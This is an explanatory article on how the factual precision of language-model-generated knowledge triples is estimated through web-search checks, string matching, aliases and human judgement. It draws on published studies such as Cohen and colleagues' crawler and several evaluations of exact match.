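# Checking language-model facts against web search results: string matching, paraphrase and human judgement

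## What a search-based fact check measures

A search-based fact check estimates how many of the facts a language model states are true. A program searches the web for each fact, keeps some of the text that comes back, and tests whether that text supports the model's statement. Researchers use the method when no list of correct answers exists, which is usually the case when a model writes down whatever it knows about a subject instead of answering set questions.

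Each fact is normally a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Boston Celtics, league, National Basketball Association). The subject is an entity, such as a particular person, place, organisation or thing. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines the object as either another entity or a literal, such as a date, a weight or a name. A fact check treats the object as the model's answer, so in this example it tests whether the model named the right league for the Boston Celtics. Researchers ultimately want to measure precision, the share of generated facts that are true.

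Researchers automate the checking because there are too many facts to check by hand. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) presents a knowledge base, or structured collection of triples, with 100 million triples extracted from a single model, GPT-4.1, for about $14,000 in fees. One person checking one triple a minute, day and night, would need about 190 years to check them all.

### Facts without an answer key

Most tests of a model's knowledge rely on gold answers, which are the answers a benchmark's key lists as correct. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes how the key for the SimpleQA benchmark was made. One person wrote a question with a single indisputable answer that should not change over time, and linked to a web page supporting that answer. A second person answered the question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.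 For example, the key gives June 24, 1896, as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Some flawed entries still got through. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared sources for 1,218 of the questions and dropped 145 because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

Facts that a model generates freely have no answer key, because nobody chose the questions beforehand. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a starting entity, such as Alan Turing, had it list the relations that apply to that entity, and then had it fill in the objects. They gave two reasons why Wikidata, a large public knowledge base that volunteers edit, would not work as a substitute for an answer key.

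Wikidata lacked many of the correct facts that the model produced, and some, such as (Boston Celtics, championships, 17), used relations outside its scheme. Other knowledge bases have similar gaps in coverage. *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering*, by West, Gabrilovich and colleagues, reports that in Freebase, once a comparable public resource, 71% of about three million people had no place of birth on record and 94% had no parents on record. Entities missing from Wikidata can still be real. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, looked up 1,000 entities that GPT-5.1 had generated, 36.8% had no Wikidata entry, but web sources confirmed that 90.5% of the missing entities existed.

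The other reason is wording. A model may write "profession" where Wikidata has "occupation", or "Bill Clinton" where it has "William Clinton", and a program has to recognise the two as equivalent before it can compare anything. The reference can also be wrong. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports inaccuracies in Wikidata triples that unfairly penalise correct answers.

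When a program checks against a gold answer, it compares two short answers, one of which somebody has vouched for, whereas a web check compares an answer with whatever text a search engine returned. That text may not address the point, may contain a mistake, or may concern another person of the same name. But a web check can be attempted on any triple, while fixed questions cover only what they ask. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) argue in *Beyond Questions* that fixed questions therefore suffer from an availability bias, because they measure only the knowledge that their designers thought to ask about.

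### Three choices in every check

The designer of any search-based fact check has to choose what to search for, what text to keep, and how to decide whether that text supports the fact. Each choice can cause the check to wrongly accept some facts and wrongly reject others.

The first possible source of error in a search-based check is the query. West and colleagues give the example of Michael Jackson, who wrote a guide to beer. The query "birthplace of Michael Jackson" returns pages about the singer, who was born in Gary, Indiana. If a model correctly says that the writer was born in Leeds, the check marks a true fact as wrong or unverified because the results don't mention Leeds. This is a false rejection. If the model confuses the two men and answers Gary, the results appear to confirm the mistake, and the check marks a false fact as correct, which is a false acceptance. Adding the title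 of the beer guide to the query brought up pages with the right birthplace.

A program can keep only the snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows in its results, or it can open the pages themselves. It can stop after one result or after fifty. For 100 entities, Giordano and Razniewski estimated that 20 web documents held on average 55% of the information in 50 documents, and 41% of the information in 200. A true fact that appears only in the unread part will look unsupported, so keeping too little text leads to false rejections. Keeping more text reduces that risk, but it also makes a crude test more likely to match the answer by accident.

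The decision rule determines how crude the test is. An exact match passes only if two answers are the same string after light clean-up, which can work against a gold answer but hardly against a page of prose. The usual string test on search results is the containment match, which passes if the object appears anywhere in the retrieved text. One of the snippets that West and colleagues reproduce for a query about Frank Zappa's mother names both his mother, Rose Marie Colimore, and his widow, Gail, so a containment match would accept the false triple (Frank Zappa, mother, Gail). The rule can also reject a true fact when the text uses an alias, another name for the same thing. For example, a text that mentions only the NBA does not contain the string "National Basketball Association". The alternative is to test whether the text entails the claim, meaning that if the text is true, the claim must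 be true too. People can judge this, and so can language models, though they make errors of their own. But no decision rule can recover a fact that the query missed or the cut-off removed.

### Setting verdicts against the truth

Each fact is either true or false, and the check can give one of two verdicts, so there are four cases. The table shows them for an invented set of 100 facts, 80 of them true.

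| | Fact is true | Fact is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 66 | 4 (false acceptances) | 70 |
| Check rejects | 14 (false rejections) | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Someone running this check sees only the right-hand column and would report a precision of 70%, when the true figure is 80%. The gap is the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of facts, which here is (4 − 14) / 100, or minus 10 points. A check can therefore give the right precision by luck. With ten errors of each kind, the estimate would be exactly 80%, even though one verdict in five would be wrong. Such a check may be good enough for estimating the average, but not for deciding which facts to delete.

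An error rate needs a stated denominator. The 14 false rejections are 17.5% of the true facts but 47% of the rejected ones. The 4 false acceptances are 20% of the false facts but only 6% of the accepted ones. Published error rates come in both forms, which are easy to confuse.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model under test. Write p for the true precision, r for the share of true facts that the check rejects, and a for the share of false facts that it accepts. The reported precision is then

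p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

With r at 17.5% and a at 20%, as in the table, a model with a true precision of 80% scores 70%, one at 50% scores 51%, and one at 20% scores almost 33%. The same check therefore understates the precision of a good model and overstates that of a poor one. Cohen and colleagues call their own search-based figure a conservative estimate, which is true as long as false rejections outnumber false acceptances. That is more likely when most of the facts are true.

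### Why "not found" differs from "false"

A check with only two verdicts gives the same verdict to a fact that the web contradicts and a fact on which the search found nothing. In database theory, the closed-world assumption treats anything missing from a collection as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small knowledge base that records Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. If someone asks whether she was a citizen of Australia, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The open-world answer is safer here because the knowledge base also omits her French citizenship. The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of employees but not a handful of search results.

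Some true facts hardly appear on the web. West and colleagues found plenty of pages naming Rose Marie Colimore as Zappa's mother, but nearly everything written about her concerns her son, and even a human searcher would struggle to find the names of her own parents. A model that named them correctly would probably fail the check.

Giordano and Razniewski used a language model to sort triples from 20 models into three groups instead of two: supported, contradicted and neutral. The retrieved passages contradicted 7.0% of the triples and did not settle another 43.8%, which were classed as neutral. One neutral triple placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, while the passages only located it in Kolkata, of which Rajarhat is a part. The models' error rate is 7.0% if none of the neutral triples are counted as false and 50.8% if all of them are. The passages cannot narrow that range because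 they do not show how many of the neutral triples are false.

Hu and colleagues met the same problem when they compared three language-model judges. The judges labelled between 76% and 84% of the triples true but disagreed about how to label the rest. The judge that used fixed query templates labelled 19.9% of the triples false and none plausible. The other two, which wrote their own queries, labelled 1.7% and 1.4% false and 19.2% and 11.7% plausible, respectively. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries, but the judges were also different models, so the comparison does not show that the queries caused it. Either way, "unverified" is more accurate than "false" for a fact that fails a search-based check.

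### Forerunners

Checking facts by search is older than large language models. *Web-Scale Information Extraction in KnowItAll (Preliminary Results)* (Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues, 2004) presented a system that extracted 54,753 facts from web pages in four days on one machine. To assess whether Liege is a city, KnowItAll took the number of hits that a search engine reported for a phrase such as "city of Liege" and divided it by the number for "Liege" alone. Without the division, common names would score too high, since "city of California" gets more hits than the same phrase does for many obscure but real cities. A classifier then combined several such ratios into a probability. For cities, this scoring raised precision from 0.71 to 0.98 while keeping 76% of the correct extractions. False rejections were a bigger problem than false acceptances, and they mainly affected names with few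 hits. Etzioni and colleagues also had a reference list of places, but they inspected apparent errors by hand in case the list omitted a place or spelled it differently. Cohen and colleagues later met the same two problems with Wikidata.

*Searching for Common Sense*, a 2005 paper by Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, describes how Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common-sense knowledge in a formal language, used web searches to filter candidate facts. The system turned each candidate into English strings such as "Iran believes in Islam", searched for them, and discarded the candidate if no page turned up. Of 627 new candidates, 61 passed and 566 failed. A reviewer found 32 of the 61 to be true and 29 false. In a sample of 53 failures, the reviewer found 8 true and 45 false. Matuszek and colleagues concluded that the filter had recognised 80% of the true facts, or 32 out of 40.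 But the 8 came from a sample of less than a tenth of the failures. If that sample was representative, about 85 of the 566 failures were true, so the filter recognised only 27% of the true facts and stopped about 94% of the false ones. The unweighted counts give 61% for the false ones.

West and colleagues (2014) used search to find the missing object, whereas in the check of Cohen and colleagues the language model supplies the object and the search only has to confirm it. The 2014 system learned which queries worked best for each relation in Freebase, collected candidate answers from the snippets and gave each a probability. For relations such as spouse, where almost any person's name could turn up as a wrong answer, using eight well-chosen queries worked better than using all of the roughly 90 available. For nationality, the system produced 366 answers with confidence above 90%, and 90%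 of them were correct. For children, it produced none above 70%.

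## The string-matching check, step by step

Cohen and colleagues published the check in 2023 and used it to grade triples they had extracted from text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family. OpenAI shut that model down on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The precision figures therefore describe a model that nobody can query any more, but the check works on triples from any source.

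*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) credits the 2023 crawler that produced the triples as an inspiration for the method behind GPTKB. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the crawler produced fewer than 100 triples per starting entity, while GPTKB v1.5 contains 100 million triples.

### How the crawler makes triples

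The crawler, LMCRAWL, starts from one seed entity and gets everything else by prompting the model. Most of its prompts contain a few worked examples followed by the new case, so the model needs no retraining.

The crawler first generates relations for a seed entity. Its prompt lists seven Wikidata entities with their relations, then names the seed. For the Philippines, the output included "capital" and "calling code". For sports teams, it repeatedly included the mascot and the largest win.

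The next prompt is for generating objects. In its basic form, it contains eight examples, such as Johnny Depp's children (Jack Depp and Lily-Rose Depp), followed by the seed and one of its relations. Because every example in this version ends with an answer, the model tends to give one even when that answer is likely to be wrong.

The full crawler therefore uses ten examples, five of which have "Don't know" as the answer. Cohen and colleagues chose those five from questions the model had answered wrongly. If the model named Klay Thompson, a basketball player, as Bill Clinton's child, they could add the question about Clinton's children to the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. When the model answers "Don't know" to a new question, the crawler adds no triple.

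The full crawler also has the model reword the questions. The model completes the phrase "is also known as" three times to collect other names for the subject, and three further prompts produce other wordings of each relation. The crawler then asks for objects using all these variants and keeps an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. Rewording finds facts that a single prompt would miss, and requiring two wordings removes some errors.

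On 20 development seeds, the "Don't know" examples raised the precision of two-hop graphs from 55.9% to 72.4% but cut the average number of facts from 87.8 to 45.8. Adding rewording increased precision to 86.4% and brought the average number of facts back up to 69.8.

A subject with four names and ten relations, with each relation worded four ways, needs up to 160 prompts for the objects alone. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, dropped the separate relation step for GPTKB because it does not scale.

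One round gives a one-hop graph, in which every triple has the seed as its subject. For a two-hop graph, the crawler repeats the procedure on the entities it found in the first round. Starting from Alan Turing, it reached computer science and then produced a triple in which computer science is named after Turing. This is the only error in the sample graph that Cohen and colleagues print. They stopped at two hops partly because of cost and partly because a wrong object in one round becomes the subject of more wrong triples in the next.

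### The check itself

The program receives a finished triple and returns one of two verdicts:

```
check(subject, relation, object):
    page   = search Google for "subject relation"
    words  = text of page, without HTML labels or links
    window = first 40 words
    if object appears as a string in window:
        return "correct"
    otherwise:
        return "incorrect"
```

Cohen and colleagues specify only that the query contains the subject and the relation, so joining them with a space is an illustrative detail.

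For the triple (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama), the query is "Barack Obama spouse". Suppose the results page begins with the following text, which is invented for this example:

> Michelle Obama (m. 1992). Barack Obama met Michelle Robinson in 1989 at a Chicago law firm, where she was his adviser. The couple married in October 1992 and have two daughters, Malia and Sasha. The family moved to Washington in January 2009.

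The fortieth word is the "in" after "Washington", so the program discards "January 2009" and anything that follows. It looks for the string "Michelle Obama", finds it at the start, and marks the triple correct. If the page had opened with a paragraph about Obama's presidency that did not name his wife, the program would have marked the same triple incorrect.

The program uses the relation only in the search. It then checks whether the returned text contains the object, without checking how the text connects the object to the subject, so the invented passage would also confirm (Barack Obama, spouse, Malia).

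### Why the object stays out of the query

Leaving out the object keeps the query from favouring pages that contain the string the program will look for. For the false triple (Barack Obama, spouse, Oprah Winfrey), a search for all three parts would favour pages that mention both people, and there are plenty of those because Winfrey campaigned for Obama. Her name would probably appear near the top of the results, and the triple would pass. A search for "Barack Obama spouse" doesn't favour pages that mention her.

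For GPTKB in 2024, Hu and colleagues instead searched for the subject and object together and kept the top five snippets. This was reasonable because a language model then judged whether the snippets supported the whole triple. A containment match on the same results would have accepted many false triples whose subject and object are merely mentioned together.

A query without the object can also work for several triples. For example, the results for "Barack Obama child" can be used to check both Malia and Sasha. But the search engine has to find the object without help. For a relation such as "notable work", a prolific writer may have dozens of correct objects, and only a few fit in 40 words.

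### Why the window is so short

A subject and a relation together make a short question, and Google often answers such questions at the top of its results page, in a box it calls a featured snippet, which holds a short excerpt from a website. According to Cohen and colleagues, the first 40 words typically contain an answer box or, failing that, some summary of the first results page. That length is about right for a featured snippet, since a study by the marketing agency Portent found very few paragraph snippets longer than 320 characters, or roughly 50 words.

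The best evidence on the quality of these boxes comes from *GooAQ* (2021), which describes a dataset built from about five million questions suggested by Google's autocomplete. About half of the questions yielded an answer from a box. Crowdworkers rated a sample of about 2,500 question–answer pairs and judged 94.5% of the answers valid. The rate was lower for short factual answers, which most resemble the object of a triple. It was 84.1% for direct knowledge look-ups and 76.0% for short answers taken from a snippet.

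Those figures probably overstate how useful answer boxes are for checking triples. The crowdworkers were told not to use Google, so they were judging whether an answer looked complete more than whether it was true. The questions were also popular and fully worded, whereas a crawler sends fragments, often about obscure subjects, and may get an answer box less often.

The text in the box doesn't always come from the first search result. Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019), in *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, studied 163,412 keywords on the Polish version of Google and found that 48% of featured snippets came from the page ranked first. In the other cases, a program that opened the top result instead of reading the box would have read a different page.

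The short window also contains fewer names that could match by accident than a full biography would, but it can still include a few wrong ones, as the invented passage shows.

With this query and this window, the check in effect compares the model's answer with Google's.

### What the string test saved

Cohen and colleagues avoided full manual annotation to keep costs down. The averages they report imply that the simple and full crawlers together produced about 8,600 triples in the two-hop graphs for their main set of 100 seeds. At one minute per triple, a person would need more than 140 hours to check them all, while a program can search 40 words for a string almost instantly.

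The saving over a language-model judge was smaller. OpenAI lists text-davinci-002 at $20 per million tokens, the word pieces that models process. If a judge needed 500 tokens for its instructions, the triple and the retrieved words, each verdict would cost one cent, and all 8,600 would cost $86. A research project could afford that, but 100 million triples would cost $1 million at the same price.

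The string test also gives the same result every time on the same text, and anyone can see why a triple failed by reading the 40 words. A judge built on text-davinci-002 would have needed its own evaluation, and the model would have been grading its own answers.

### Which labels came from people

The published precision figures combine automatic verdicts with human ones, in proportions that differ between two sets of seeds.

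The main set has 100 seeds, four from each of 25 categories such as politicians, paintings and plants. For each category, Cohen and colleagues ranked the entities by their number of Wikidata facts, which they took as a rough measure of popularity. They drew two seeds at random from the whole list and two from the top 1,000. The set therefore includes England and Freddie Mercury but also many people and things that few readers would recognise. The head set has 20 seeds that almost everyone knows, including Aristotle, Canada and Lionel Messi.

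People labelled every triple in the head set's graphs and the main set's one-hop graphs, and a random 20% of the triples in the main set's two-hop graphs. The automatic check labelled the rest. Cohen and colleagues say that people labelled about 30% of each graph.

The human labellers looked facts up on sources they trusted, such as Google and Wikipedia, so their labels also depend on the web. But a person can try another query, open a page and recognise an answer that is worded differently.

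This arrangement saved the most labour, because the two-hop graphs of the main set contained the most triples. It also meant checking many of the obscure subjects automatically, though a search for them is more likely to find nothing useful. The second hop partly offsets this, since even an obscure person usually leads to a well-known city or country.

### The reported precision

The table compares the full crawler with a simple version that uses no "Don't know" examples or rewording and always takes the model's most probable output. Brackets show the average number of verified facts per seed.

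| Seeds and depth | Simple crawler | Full crawler | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, one-hop | 54.6% (6.2) | 83.3% (5.4) | People |
| Main set, two-hop | 43.4% (26.1) | 82.0% (21.4) | Mostly the automatic check |
| Head set, one-hop | 80.3% (14.4) | 91.5% (11.0) | People |
| Head set, two-hop | 62.1% (82.3) | 90.9% (61.2) | People |

Only the 43.4% and 82.0% figures come mostly from the automatic check. Cohen and colleagues summarise their results as a precision of 82–92%. The 82% covers a mixture of famous and obscure seeds, while the 92% comes from human judgement and covers 20 famous seeds.

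The labelling method on the main set changes between one hop and two, which makes the results harder to compare. The simple crawler's precision falls from 54.6% to 43.4%, but some of that fall could come from the automatic check rejecting true facts. People labelled both depths of the head set, where the simple crawler's precision fell further, from 80.3% to 62.1%, while the full crawler's hardly changed. The second hop therefore does reduce the simple crawler's precision, at least for famous seeds.

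The comparison between the two crawlers is sturdier. Suppose the check's two error rates, r for true facts rejected and a for false facts accepted, are the same for both crawlers. If their true precisions are p₁ and p₂, the reported gap between them is

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − r − a).

The check then makes the gap look smaller than it is. With r at 17.5% and a at 20%, a true gap of 40 points would appear as 25. The check could exaggerate the full crawler's advantage only if it worked differently on the two sets of facts, which is possible because facts the model repeats under several wordings may also be the easiest to find on the web. Even so, on graphs labelled entirely by people, the full crawler leads by 28.7 points for the main set's one-hop graphs and 28.8 points for the head set's two-hop graphs.

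The number of facts per seed also depends on the check, because Cohen and colleagues count only verified triples. They report this number instead of recall, the share of all true facts that the crawler found, because they had no complete list of true facts from which to calculate it. Dividing the number of verified facts by the precision gives a rough estimate of how many triples each crawler generated. For the main set's two-hop graphs, the simple crawler produced about 60 triples per seed, of which 34 failed the check, and the full crawler produced about 26, of which 5 failed. The full crawler therefore produced about 5 fewer verified facts per seed, but also about 29 fewer failures.

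Cohen and colleagues regard the automatic check as conservative and believe that the true precision of the two-hop graphs is higher than they report. They argue that a triple that passes is very likely true, but that a true triple can fail because the search missed the answer or the strings differ, as happened with triples about the Boston Celtics' league and the country of Marble Arch. To test this claim, they inspected 1,000 verdicts by hand and found that 4.1% of the accepted triples were wrong and 22% of the rejected ones were true.

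## Why string matching rejects correct answers

Cohen and colleagues give two examples of true triples that their check rejected. They list (Boston Celtics, league, National Basketball Association (NBA)) under inexact string matching, and it passed when they dropped "(NBA)" from the object. The other example, (Marble Arch, country, United Kingdom), is listed under paraphrases and passed when they changed the object to "England".

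The object of the basketball triple is the league's full name followed by its abbreviation in brackets, so string matching fails on a text that uses only the full name. A program can fix this formatting problem by deleting the bracketed abbreviation, which requires no knowledge of basketball.

The Marble Arch triple is harder to fix because deleting characters from "United Kingdom" cannot produce "England". Both answers are correct, but "England" is more specific because England is part of the United Kingdom. The triple failed because of this difference in granularity, so "paraphrase" is not quite the right word for it. A text that places Marble Arch in England entails that it is in the United Kingdom, but a program can work that out only if it knows how the two places are related.

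### Longer objects are harder to find

Any text that contains "National Basketball Association (NBA)" also contains "National Basketball Association" and "Association", but a text can contain the shorter strings without the full one. Cutting characters from either end of an object can therefore turn a fail into a pass, but never the reverse. This applies to false triples as well as true ones. For example, the object "Association" would match a text about the Football Association.

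A model's writing style can therefore change its score. Suppose two models both have a true precision of 80%, and the check accepts 20% of the false facts from each. One model writes plain names, and the check rejects 10% of its true facts. The other adds abbreviations in brackets, and the check rejects 30% of its true facts. The reported precision is then 76% for the first model and 60% for the second.

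Benchmarks usually check whether the model's answer contains a short gold answer, so extra words in the model's answer cannot cause a rejection. A search-based check instead looks for the model's object in the retrieved text, which must contain every extra word in the right place. Benchmark studies are therefore a better guide to which kinds of wording cause correct answers to be rejected than to how often a search-based check will fail.

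### What exact match missed in 2023

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem using 12 systems' answers to 301 questions drawn at random from NQ-open, a benchmark based on real Google queries. Ten of the systems retrieved Wikipedia passages before answering. The other two were OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with two different prompts, both without retrieval.

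The systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged each one without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 answers, or 13.6%, and a third person settled those.

With only the question in its prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgement. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples added 21.3 points under exact match but only 4.4 under human judgement, so they probably did more to teach the model the answer key's short form than to improve its answers. Across all 12 systems, human judgement raised the score by 24 points on average.

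Exact match had missed 493 correct answers. The table shows why, with the nearest equivalent in a search-based check.

| Reason for the miss | Share | Example | Equivalent in a search-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" | The text words the object differently |
| List-style question | 20.6% | The US Postal Service, missing from the listed government monopolies | The text names other correct objects |
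| Granularity mismatch | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | The text is more or less specific than the object |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico | The text concerns a namesake or contains a mistake |

In 11.4% of all misses, the answer meant the same as the gold answer but differed by a word or two, as with "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Another 10.1% were full sentences that contained the gold answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the gold answer was "1995". A benchmark can accept these sentences by checking whether they contain the gold answer. A search-based check would rarely find a match if it used such a sentence as the object, because hardly any page would contain the same sentence. Crawlers mostly avoid this problem by prompting for short objects.

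List-style relations are probably a bigger problem for a search-based check than for a benchmark, because an answer key has no 40-word limit.

### When the ranking changes

String matching would still rank models correctly if it lowered every model's score by the same amount. Kamalloo and colleagues measured how well automatic rankings agreed with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.23 for the exact-match ranking and 0.75 for the ranking produced by text-davinci-003 when it judged each answer against the gold answer.

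Most of the disagreement comes from the two language-model entries. Exact match ranked them in the last two places, while people ranked the version with worked examples first and the other joint fourth. The remaining ten systems all wrote short answers, and their published scores give a tau of about 0.66. Exact match therefore ranks systems reasonably well only when they write in a similar style.

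The model used as a judge, text-davinci-003, had trouble with long answers. It had also produced some of the answers being judged. When it answered without worked examples, people marked 86 of its answers wrong, and 47 of these contained claims that no source supported. As a judge, text-davinci-003 accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4 accepted 9. As a result, text-davinci-003 ranked its own version without worked examples first of the 12 systems.

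*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a larger scale and produced a collection of judged answers called EVOUNA. Five systems answered 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, and 1,938 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, string matching scored the retrieval system DPR+FiD at 59.2% and ChatGPT-3.5 at 57.9%. Human judges scored both systems higher and put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead, with 73.0% against 68.9% for DPR+FiD.

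On TriviaQA, string matching scored every system 7.4 to 8.1 points too low, and the ranking did not change. On Natural Questions, the shortfall ranged from 9.7 to 17.0 points, and two systems swapped places. Wang and colleagues also report a second set of human scores for Natural Questions, including 63.0% for ChatGPT-3.5, that contradicts the set used here. The error rates they report for string matching fit only the first set, so the second is probably a mistake.

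The scoring method also changes the ranking of more recent models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, had models write down relevant triples before answering, then scored the answers by exact match and with a model judge. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-4o scored 43.8% under exact match and 66.2% with the judge. Llama-4-Scout was 3.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash under exact match but 15.1 points behind with the judge. A model judge can be wrong, so this reversal does not prove that Gemini was better.

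Some evidence favours string matching. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, reports correlations above 0.85 between systems' average string-overlap scores and their average human scores, and suggests this is because many of the answers are names. The objects of triples are often names too, so string matching may be good enough for comparing averages, though not for judging individual facts.

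### Newer measurements

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, August 2026) reports a test on answers from two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B. People judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

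They then tested the same rules on answers from EVOUNA, most of which came from chat systems that write in full sentences. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, showing the share of correct answers that the string test rejected.

| Answers tested | Exact match | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Kamalloo and colleagues, DPR | 22% | – |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, text-davinci-003 without examples | 82% | – |
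| Wang and colleagues, language models on Natural Questions | – | 20–24% |
| Wang and colleagues, language models on TriviaQA | – | 9–10% |
| Feng and colleagues, two recent models | 42% | 17% |
| Feng and colleagues, EVOUNA answers | 82% | 28% |

The figures in the exact-match column vary mostly because the answers differ in length, so the variation is weak evidence of whether models have become easier or harder to grade. The figures are also not comparable with the 22% that Cohen and colleagues report, which is the share of rejected triples that were true.

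The containment figures differ partly because the two groups defined "correct" differently. Wang and colleagues' annotators compared answers with the gold answers, while Feng and colleagues' annotators looked the facts up. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct.

False rejections can also distort decisions that rest on the verdicts. Feng and colleagues used exact-match verdicts to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. Under exact match, the chosen rules looked better than the unadjusted confidence, but under human judgement they were worse. With a cut-off of 0.8, they accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, and 7.8 fewer wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Anyone who uses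 a string test to decide which generated facts to keep runs the same kind of risk.

### Cleaning up case and punctuation

The simplest way to make a string test less strict is to clean up both strings before comparing them, usually by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation and articles. Kamalloo and colleagues found 493 misses even after doing this.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) lists "F.B.I." among the valid ways of writing Federal Bureau of Investigation that an exact comparison would reject. Removing punctuation turns "F.B.I." into "FBI", but it also turns "s-block" into "sblock", which does not match "s block", the answer it is paired with in the 2023 study. Replacing punctuation with spaces makes that pair match, but turns "F.B.I." into "F B I", which does not match "FBI". A program can try both versions.

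Cleaning up can also make an object too short. The name of the band The Who becomes "who", a word that appears in most biographies. The false triple (Mick Jagger, member of, The Who) would then pass the check against almost any text about Jagger.

This step does not help the basketball triple much. Without its punctuation, the object becomes "national basketball association nba", which still does not match text that leaves out the abbreviation.

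### Stripping brackets

Deleting brackets and their contents fixes the basketball triple, but it causes problems when the bracketed text distinguishes two things with the same name. "Treaty of Paris (1763)" is one such name. It is among the difficult cases that Hu and colleagues used when preparing GPTKB 2.0, the 2026 knowledge base they extracted from GPT-5.1.

The Treaty of Paris of 1763 ended the Seven Years' War, and a different Treaty of Paris ended the American War of Independence in 1783. The triple (American War of Independence, ended by, Treaty of Paris (1763)) is therefore false. Without the year in brackets, its object is just "Treaty of Paris", which matches any text that correctly names the 1783 treaty, so the check accepts the triple.

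A more careful rule would delete bracketed text only if it contains the initials of the words before it. It would remove "(NBA)" but keep "(1763)" and the "(film)" in "Munich (film)", which distinguishes the film from the city.

### Alias lists

Without a list of aliases, the program still wrongly rejects a text that says only "the NBA". In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added aliases from knowledge bases to the gold answers of three benchmarks, which raised the exact-match score on all three. *CFMatch* (2024) describes a similar step using Wikipedia, but makes it optional because it takes more computing.

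Aliases from a knowledge base help mainly with well-known names. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that numbers and common phrases are unlikely to have entries. The program also has to find the right entry, and the model's wording may not match it.

GPTKB 2.0 built its alias list automatically, so the list contains some mistakes. To make each entity appear only once, it used a smaller model to decide whether each name GPT-5.1 produced referred to an entity already in the collection. If the model decided it did, the name became an alias of that entity. This reduced about 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities.

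Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples in which the object's name differed from the main name of the entity the program had merged it into. The merge was right in 91 cases. The program correctly treated "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" as another name for the MBTA, but it wrongly merged GSettings with dconf. On Linux, GSettings is the interface that programs use to read and change settings, and dconf is usually the system that stores them.

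With that wrong alias, a false triple saying that a desktop stores its settings in GSettings would pass the check if the text names dconf. Because the sample had only 100 triples, the true share of correct merges could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Sampling triples also made common aliases more likely to be selected than rare ones. If rare aliases are more often wrong, more than 9% of the aliases on the list are wrong.

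Even a correct alias can match by accident, and the United States has 128 aliases in GPTKB 2.0. If "America" is one of them, string matching would accept the false triple (Amazon River, country, United States of America) based on a text that places the river in South America.

The opposite mistake is to treat two names for the same thing as different things, which causes correct answers to be rejected. Hu and colleagues took 100 entities and checked the 20 most similar names for each. They found duplicates for 5 of the entities, but note that this method can miss duplicates whose names are very different. Abbreviations often look very different from their full forms.

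### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a pattern that matches a set of strings. The pattern `N\.?B\.?A` makes each full stop optional, so it matches both "NBA" and "N.B.A". It also matches the last three letters of "WNBA", the women's league. The false triple (Indiana Fever, league, NBA) would therefore pass if a text correctly said that the team plays in the WNBA.

A program can avoid matching part of a longer word by requiring the match to begin and end at word boundaries. But that rule rejects the object "Catholic priest" if the text says "one of three Catholic priests", which plain containment would accept.

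*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of how benchmarks grade answers to questions about images, counts a match only if the gold answer appears between word boundaries and has more than three characters. The length rule avoids many accidental matches, but in a search-based check it would always reject "NBA", "UK" and "USA".

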